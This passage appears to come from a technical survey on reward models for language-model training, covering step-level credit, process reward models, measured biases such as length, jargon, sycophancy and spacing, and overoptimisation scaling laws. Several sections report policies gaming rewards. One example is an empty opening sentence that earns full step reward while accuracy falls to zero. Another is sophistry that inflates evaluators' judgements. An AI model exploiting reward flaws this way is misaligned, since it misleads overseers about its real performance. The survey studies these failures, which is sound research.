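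The researchers compared this with equal shares and with a single reward at the end. These are the average scores during training, as judged by the reward model:

| Task | Attention shares | Equal shares | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the gain, so spreading the reward mattered more than choosing which tokens received it. Spreading the reward also helped on long reviews. At 140 to 160 tokens, training on the end score often failed, while training on any of the spread-out rewards remained stable. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention shares to the one trained on the end score 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include equal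 shares.

Attention gives more credit to the tokens that the last layer draws on, whether they help or harm. Attention weights are never negative, so a good sentence and a bad one in the same response get credit of the same sign. *SCAR* (2025) adds that much of the relevant processing happens in earlier layers. It instead splits the score according to Shapley values, and reports faster convergence and higher final rewards than with attention or a score given only at the end.

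Chan and colleagues argue that their method is potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their potential includes the score of the finished response, which the tokens written so far do not determine. Suppose the last token can be X or Y. With X, the response scores 1 and the token's share is 0.1. With Y, the response scores 0.5 and the token's share is 0.8. If the shares replace the end score, the last token earns 0.1 for X and 0.4 for Y. An algorithm that credits an action only with the reward from that point on will favor Y, although the response with X scores twice as high. The total rewards still rank the complete responses correctly, but training may not follow that ranking. The experiments showed no sign of this problem, since the attention policies obtained higher scores.

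None of these redistributions removes a bias from the score. If the reward model gives too much credit for length, long responses keep their inflated totals, and easier optimisation may lead the policy to them sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and saw no more over-optimisation than with ordinary training, but they did not explore it fully.

### Models that judge each step

A process reward model scores the latest step of a solution, given the prompt and the solution so far. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats an ordinary reward model, also called an outcome reward model, as the special case in which the whole response is one step. Razin and colleagues note that implicit reward models can also score steps, so their sensitivity to wording could affect step credit too.

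The training labels determine what a step score means. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which is expensive, or a language model can complete the solution many times from each step, and the label then depends on how often it reaches the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that labels of the second kind measure the chance of later success rather than the step's validity. They could be high for a wrong step that the model usually corrects, or low for a valid step towards a difficult proof.

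The rule for combining the scores creates preferences of its own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as its reward, while other methods add up the scores or take the lowest. With invented step scores, the rules give:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one of them wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 3.7 | −2.72 | 0.1 |
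| Two correct steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.21 | 0.9 |
| One opening sentence with no content | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Summing favours the long, flawed solution, while the other two rules favour the empty sentence. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a policy trained with summed rewards learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. Taking the lowest score instead reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most.

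### Whether step rewards add spurious cues

Step labels can keep a reward model from crediting wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Labels based on the final answer reward such solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on identical sets of mathematical solutions and changed only the supervision. Models trained on step labels did better at every data size than those trained on final answers. They also did better than models whose outcome labels came from a larger process reward model, which is less likely to reward a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

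*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor that grows polynomially with episode length. It suggests that any advantage of step labels seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than the labels themselves.

Optimising a policy against step scores can introduce new cues. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only scores from a process reward model. With a Skywork model, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen model, which looks for the first error, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps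 and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which earned the full reward because it contained no mistake.

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to new problems and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest could come from better reasoning or from other features that survive rephrasing.

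A test on ordinary solutions would have missed this, because before any policy training, rephrasing changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average and the Qwen model's by 0.01. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models mainly detect fluency, but their results for the Qwen model only partly fit this conclusion. Changing the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched lowered that model's scores by 0.85 on average.

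The experiment had no policy trained on final answers, so it doesn't show that step rewards are worse than outcome rewards. A small model that almost never solves AIME problems would also have received very little reward for correct answers.

Comparisons between outcome and process rewards often vary both the number of rewards per episode and whether those rewards are learned. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on checking the final answer against the truth, and warns that step rewards can encourage wordy, empty steps. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, while process reward models are learned and can be biased. For an essay or a legal memo there is usually no automatic checker, so the outcome reward is learned too and may have the same weaknesses.

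Learned step scores also depend on how closely the problems resemble the training data. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which trained process reward models did worse than language models prompted to judge the steps when the problems differed from that data. Its own method uses a general-purpose model to judge each step of an agent's work and adds the result to credit derived from outcomes.

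Combining the signals does not necessarily prevent hacking. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) gives each step the reward $\alpha p_t + \beta \Delta_t$, where $p_t$ is the step's local quality and $\Delta_t$ is its contribution to the outcome. The paper argues that the outcome term protects against hacking, but an empty step with $p_t = 0.9$ and $\Delta_t = 0$ still receives $0.9\alpha$. If the rewards are summed over steps, a policy can increase its total by adding empty steps.

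## Which features trained reward models reward

Researchers test which features a trained reward model rewards by comparing its scores for pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. These comparisons suggest that some reward models favour padding, jargon and vagueness more than people do, and that several recent models penalise long answers, whereas an older one rewarded them. The results depend heavily on how researchers build the pairs.

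### Why correlation is not enough

Comparing a reward model's average scores for existing answers with and without a feature can show a large effect even when the feature makes no difference to the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this comparison the naive estimate.

Suppose a reward model gives a film review −1 if it contains typos and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the review is positive. If 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones contain typos, the negative reviews average −0.6 and the positive ones −0.1. The naive estimate, which is the difference between these averages, wrongly credits a positive tone with adding half a point. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

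The quantity of interest is a causal effect, meaning how much the score would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Averaged over prompts and responses, this is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the feature. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so someone has to write the other.

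### Rewriting a response twice

Researchers can ask a language model to write the missing version of a review by changing only its tone, but the model tends to change other things too. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. In the invented example, suppose the researchers compare each review with a rewrite that has the opposite tone and no typos. The positive reviews then score 0.1 lower than their negative rewrites, and the negative reviews score 0.6 lower than their positive rewrites. With equal numbers of each, the researchers would estimate that a positive tone adds 0.25 to the score, although the true effect is still zero.

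Reber and colleagues' method, the rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator (RATE), rewrites each response a second time to restore the feature's original value. It then compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original's score. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that gives the feature the value $w$. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\ R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

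In the example, neither rewrite contains typos, so the estimate is zero. Changes that are not corrections cancel in the same way. In one film review, GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" and then into "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the invented break-up, so it has little effect on the comparison.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate if two conditions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must be additive with the effect of the other features. Rewrites for length may violate the first condition, because a language model may add useful examples when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten it. RATE would then count the value of the examples as an effect of length.

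To test the method on a feature with a known effect, the researchers chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole dataset, the errors of the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

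Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several high-ranking reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models had been designed to reduce several biases of another, including its preference for length. The improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the naive one, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

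The method is fairly cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But the result depends on the instruction given to the rewriter. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" describe different features, and there is no objective test of whether a rewrite has changed the intended feature.

### Skew and miscalibration

A feature's effect on the score doesn't show whether a reward model is wrong to prefer it, since people may prefer it too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the same counterfactual pairs as the models. They built each pair by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite the result to reduce that feature.

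They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the exaggerated feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority. A model can match people on skew and still differ from them on individual pairs. If people prefer the longer answer in three pairs out of ten, and the model prefers it in three different pairs, both have a skew of 30%, but the model's miscalibration is 60%.

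Skew depends only on which version scores higher, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. RATE's average effect measures the size of the preference, but not whether people share it.

### Five features compared with human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users, and a vague answer makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. They used 100 questions for each feature. They tested four reward models trained on a version of the Skywork data, and also asked three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) directly which answer was better.

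On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the features differed a great deal:

- **Length:** the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did so in 33.7%.
- **Structure:** the reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People did so about equally often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.
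- **Jargon:** the reward models preferred the more technical answer in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models preferred the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who did so about half the time. Miscalibration was still 40.6%.
- **Vagueness:** the reward models preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs, and miscalibration was again above 50%.

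The reward models chose the plainer version in 40% of the length pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs, so they did not strongly prefer long or technical answers. Their choices differed from people's mostly because people disliked padding and jargon, and the reward models penalized them too little. The language models used as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, well above the human rate.

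Some of the measured conflict may come from the human judgements. Agreement between judges was scored by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. It was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so all three judges agreed on only about 16% and 22% of the pairs. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, though here they could also declare a tie, which made unanimous votes rarer. When judges agree this rarely, even a good reward model will often disagree with the majority. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

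The vagueness result has other weaknesses. The test questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged the answers themselves. In their example pair, the vague answer is also a list of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. If many pairs were like this, the reward models may have been responding partly to structure, which they strongly preferred in the other test.

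### From the training data to the preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore lower its training loss by giving both features some credit.

They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was moderately more likely to choose it (+0.36). The researchers conclude that models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

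Part of this amplification could come from the measurement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. A reward model that gave structure exactly this much credit would have learned the right strength from the data. But it would score the structured answer higher in every pair that differed only in structure, so its skew would be 100%. In ordinary training pairs, the answers also differ in quality, which often outweighs the 0.64. The comparison with people on the same rewritten pairs is better evidence of a problem, because the people also saw answers that differed mainly in one feature.

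The imbalance in the data doesn't explain every preference. For vagueness, length and sycophancy, the labels in the training sample had about the same correlation with the feature as the new human judgements did, so the training data don't obviously favour vague or padded answers more than people do. The reward models may have learned these preferences through correlated features, or the training process and the base model may have contributed.

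### Length in older and newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested the effect of length using school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked for correctness. Each problem had three solutions: an incorrect one, a correct one of similar length, and a more verbose version of the correct one. The shorter correct solutions averaged 171 words and the verbose versions 477. If length made no difference, a reward model would rank the two correct versions above the incorrect one equally often.

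The researchers tested five reward models. One, built on a language model called DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The others are much newer and, apart from the smallest, all rank near the top of public benchmarks. The last column of the table comes from separate data, the answers in RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats the incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats the incorrect one | Correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 |
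|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and its high accuracy on the verbose solutions came from their length. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers think this overcorrected, so that a short wrong answer can now score higher than a long right one.

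The simple correlations in the last column can be misleading because they combine answers to many different prompts. A prompt that calls for long answers may have a higher average score for reasons unrelated to length. All five correlations are positive, so an auditor relying on them would conclude that every model rewards length. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, using prompts from a collection of general instructions, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

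In the mathematics test, a language model with eight billion parameters wrote the verbose versions in a single rewrite, and it may have introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow. If so, reward models would be partly right to score these versions lower, but this could not explain the opposite result for DeBERTa.

The three studies don't support a general claim that reward models prefer long answers. RATE found a much smaller effect of length than naive measurements did. The Skywork-trained models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured padding more than people did, but newer Skywork models penalised padding in mathematics. The studies used different reward models and different kinds of added text, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

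### Hedging and agreement with the user

Reward models also respond to how confident an answer sounds. *One Bias After Another* compared direct answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using four sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones could reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one. But it should score both above a wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one.

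Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the direct one, but AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged one 62.6% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions.

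In another test, the researchers added a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest score. Ideally, a reward model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's own correctness was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst.

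To measure sycophancy, they added a sentence to the question in which the user suggested an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so a model unaffected by it would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect one:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Agrees with an incorrect suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
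|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest pattern of agreement, following nearly all correct suggestions and more than half of the incorrect ones. DeBERTa agrees with correct suggestions no more often than with incorrect ones, even though it had already chosen the correct answer in every case. The extra sentence may simply have disrupted its scores. Hedging reduced DeBERTa's accuracy the least, probably because it often failed to choose the correct answer even without hedging.

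This is a narrower test of sycophancy than the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used opinions such as "modern art is lazy". On those questions, the reward models favored agreeable answers about as often as people did. A reward model can therefore reward friendly language about as much as people do and still give too much reward to responses that accept a user's wrong answer to a factual question.

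### Answer order and style

The order of the options in a question can also change which answer gets the highest score. When *One Bias After Another* moved the correct option through positions A to D, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points. The paper also tested options listed in an ordinary sentence. In this format, DeBERTa was 37.2 points more accurate on mathematics questions when the correct option came last, while Skywork-Llama-8B was 24.3 points more accurate when it came first. Skywork-Llama-8B showed no difference on a set of mixed reasoning tasks.

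The style of particular language models usually has a weaker influence. The researchers estimated how typical an answer was of one language model by comparing its probability under that model with its median probability under nine others. Some styles correlated with higher rewards and others with lower ones. These are correlations in existing text, as in the memorisation study by Verhoeven and colleagues, so some styles may score higher because the answers are better.

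### Searching for biases automatically

The tests so far all start with a feature that someone already suspects the reward model favors. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to search for unsuspected features in Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time.

The evolutionary search starts with prompts on a single topic, such as opinions about politicians. Several language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that seem more common among the high-scoring answers. To test each feature, a rewriter adds it to existing answers, and the researchers measure the average change in reward and how often a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the new version. The search keeps the features that most increase the reward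 but that the judge disfavors, generates variations of them, and tests those.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward and the judge prefers it in fewer than half of the pairs. From 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them met both conditions on new prompts with strong statistical evidence. One of these was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it in four steps, after one of the original answers happened to contain a typo:

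| Step | Proposed feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

On new prompts about politics, triple spacing added between 1.0 and 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter. The effect varied widely by topic. It was +2.37 when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and −3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The average over all 20 topics was only about 0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics evenly could have missed the bias.

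The search found that the reward model favoured an unsourced quotation from a named official in answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a wider preference and tested it by adding specific, subtly false details to answers. The details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 15.6% of the time. This kind of bias matters more than odd spacing because language models invent details even without being rewarded for it.

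A simpler explanation for some of the other findings may be that the higher reward was for a fuller answer rather than the particular advice. Many of the printed examples start from a very short refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence of advice. The rewriter was told to keep the length about the same, but one extra sentence can triple the length of a refusal. One of these supposed biases was suggesting professional support to a user who might be distressed by a conspiracy theory, and many people might not consider that a fault.

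Wang and colleagues usually used the original answer as the version without the feature and rewrote only the other version, so a rewriter's unwanted changes would not cancel as they do in RATE. To reduce this problem, they used rewriters from three companies and looked for effects that appeared with at least two of them. They used no human judges, but they checked the final list themselves and printed examples for readers to assess.

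To see what the search might miss, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model. The search was best at proposing features that some of the original answers had and others lacked. None of the original answers had triple spacing, so the repeated variations were useful. Searches with more rounds also did better than one that generated all its ideas at the start, but the researchers ran each version only once.

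### When a preference for length or structure is legitimate

A preference for lists is a fault only where lists don't improve the answer, and that depends on the question. Wang and colleagues measured how seven kinds of formatting changed Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards, first on a broad mixture of prompts and then on requests for how-to guides:

| Feature added | Broad mixture | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
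| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Opening such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

The reward model strongly favours lists for instructions but has no general preference for lists. This looks sensible, because someone following a recipe or repairing a tap needs to see where one step ends and the next begins. The human comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues is consistent with this, since people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. Their agreement doesn't prove that the structure is useful, because people may also choose a list for looking well organised, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn that preference too.

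Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends largely on what the extra words contain. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also mentions jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes. Much of the long answer is padding, but a reader who wanted practical advice could reasonably prefer it. A test that treats every preference for the longer answer as bias would count that choice as a mistake.

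*One Bias After Another* avoids this problem by allowing the reward to depend on length, as long as length alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. DeBERTa and the newer models fail this test in opposite directions. The test works well for mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or long. It is much harder to apply to an essay or a legal memo, where adding words may also change the quality.

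The value of jargon depends on the reader, as in the earlier example of medical experts and laypeople. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the technical versions for "a technically proficient audience", but recruited their judges from a general online platform. Specialists might have chosen the technical version more often than these judges, who chose it 20.9% of the time.

A preference can also be right for ordinary answers and wrong for extreme ones. People who prefer 300 words to 100 may not want 3,000, and a numbered list that helps with four steps may be tiresome with forty. The tests described here mostly compare two versions of an answer, one with more of a feature than the other. They can show that a reward model favours more of the feature, but not how much is too much.

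## How policies exploit or misread a reward

A policy can behave badly by exploiting a faulty reward, as when a chatbot pads its answers because long answers score well. It can also misread a correct reward, as when an agent runs to where the prize usually was and ignores the prize when it is somewhere else.

The score helps to tell these cases apart. The padded answers score highly, so the score doesn't reveal the problem, but the agent that misses the prize gets no reward, and anyone who checks its score in the new situation will see the failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can suffer from both problems if its developers specify the goal imperfectly and the policy then generalises badly.

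### How optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes

Optimisation favours high scores, whether or not they are accurate, so it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. These responses may be so rare in the data that nobody ever tested the reward model on them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their values on a spurious feature are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward model gives 60% of the weight to quality and 40% to the spurious feature, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer gets the highest reward.

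Suppose the starting policy gives the worst answer 1% of the time and the other two equally often. If we sample pairs of different answers from this policy, the reward model ranks 96% of them correctly, because nearly all of them compare the first two answers. The exact solution for the KL-penalised objective then gives the optimal policy for each penalty coefficient β:

| β | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
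|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.0% | 0.551 | 0.747 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.593 | 0.832 |
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.621 | 0.874 |
| 0.005 | 52.4% | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first the policy mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the best one, which is a real improvement. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, the policy can only raise its reward by giving the worst answer more often. As β falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the average reward rises by 0.01, but the average quality falls by 0.24.

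### The overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies with the gold model.

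They expressed the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the peak comes at $d = 2$, which is a divergence of 4 and takes about 150 samples. The benefit disappears at $d = 4$, which is a divergence of 16 and would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$, and the benefit disappears at $e$ times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula for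 the gold score probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

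A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a given divergence is not a safe limit for both methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

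### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

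If the noise has a third of the true score's variance, three quarters of the gain in measured score is real. The policy keeps improving, but by less than its measured score does. A feature that correlates with quality without causing it can have a similar effect. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length may add words without adding information.

The true score falls only if the reward model's error grows as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that length is good without limit, although extra words stop helping beyond some length. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

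Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-N still picks the response with the highest true reward. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showing that, with methods that select among a model's outputs, the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

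### What researchers have measured since

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but the quadratic in $d$ that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the hump shape more strongly than the exact formula.

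Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable true score depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

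$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ imposes a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The largest of $n$ normally distributed values grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, the data contain no more information for optimisation to use.

They tested the effect of the number of comparisons, $M$, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, but for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also contained more prompts, and the result combines the effects of quantity and variety.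 The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies, and a model supplied all the preferences.

Two newer experiments did train policies, though their rewards were not necessarily learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined modestly, averaging 28.2% late in training, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

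The damage was much greater in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy reward. On 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test of early checkpoints, accuracy dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. Those measurements show no early improvement like that in Gao and colleagues' curves.

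A gold model also leaves out the mistakes that people make. Judges sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly would reward such responses too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry" in which RLHF raised human evaluators' perception of performance by 9.4 points, while the true measure fell by 1.8.

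#### Updating the reward model during training

One response to overoptimisation is to collect new judgements on the current policy's output and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that their coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b' d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining also slowed overoptimisation with diminishing gains in experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

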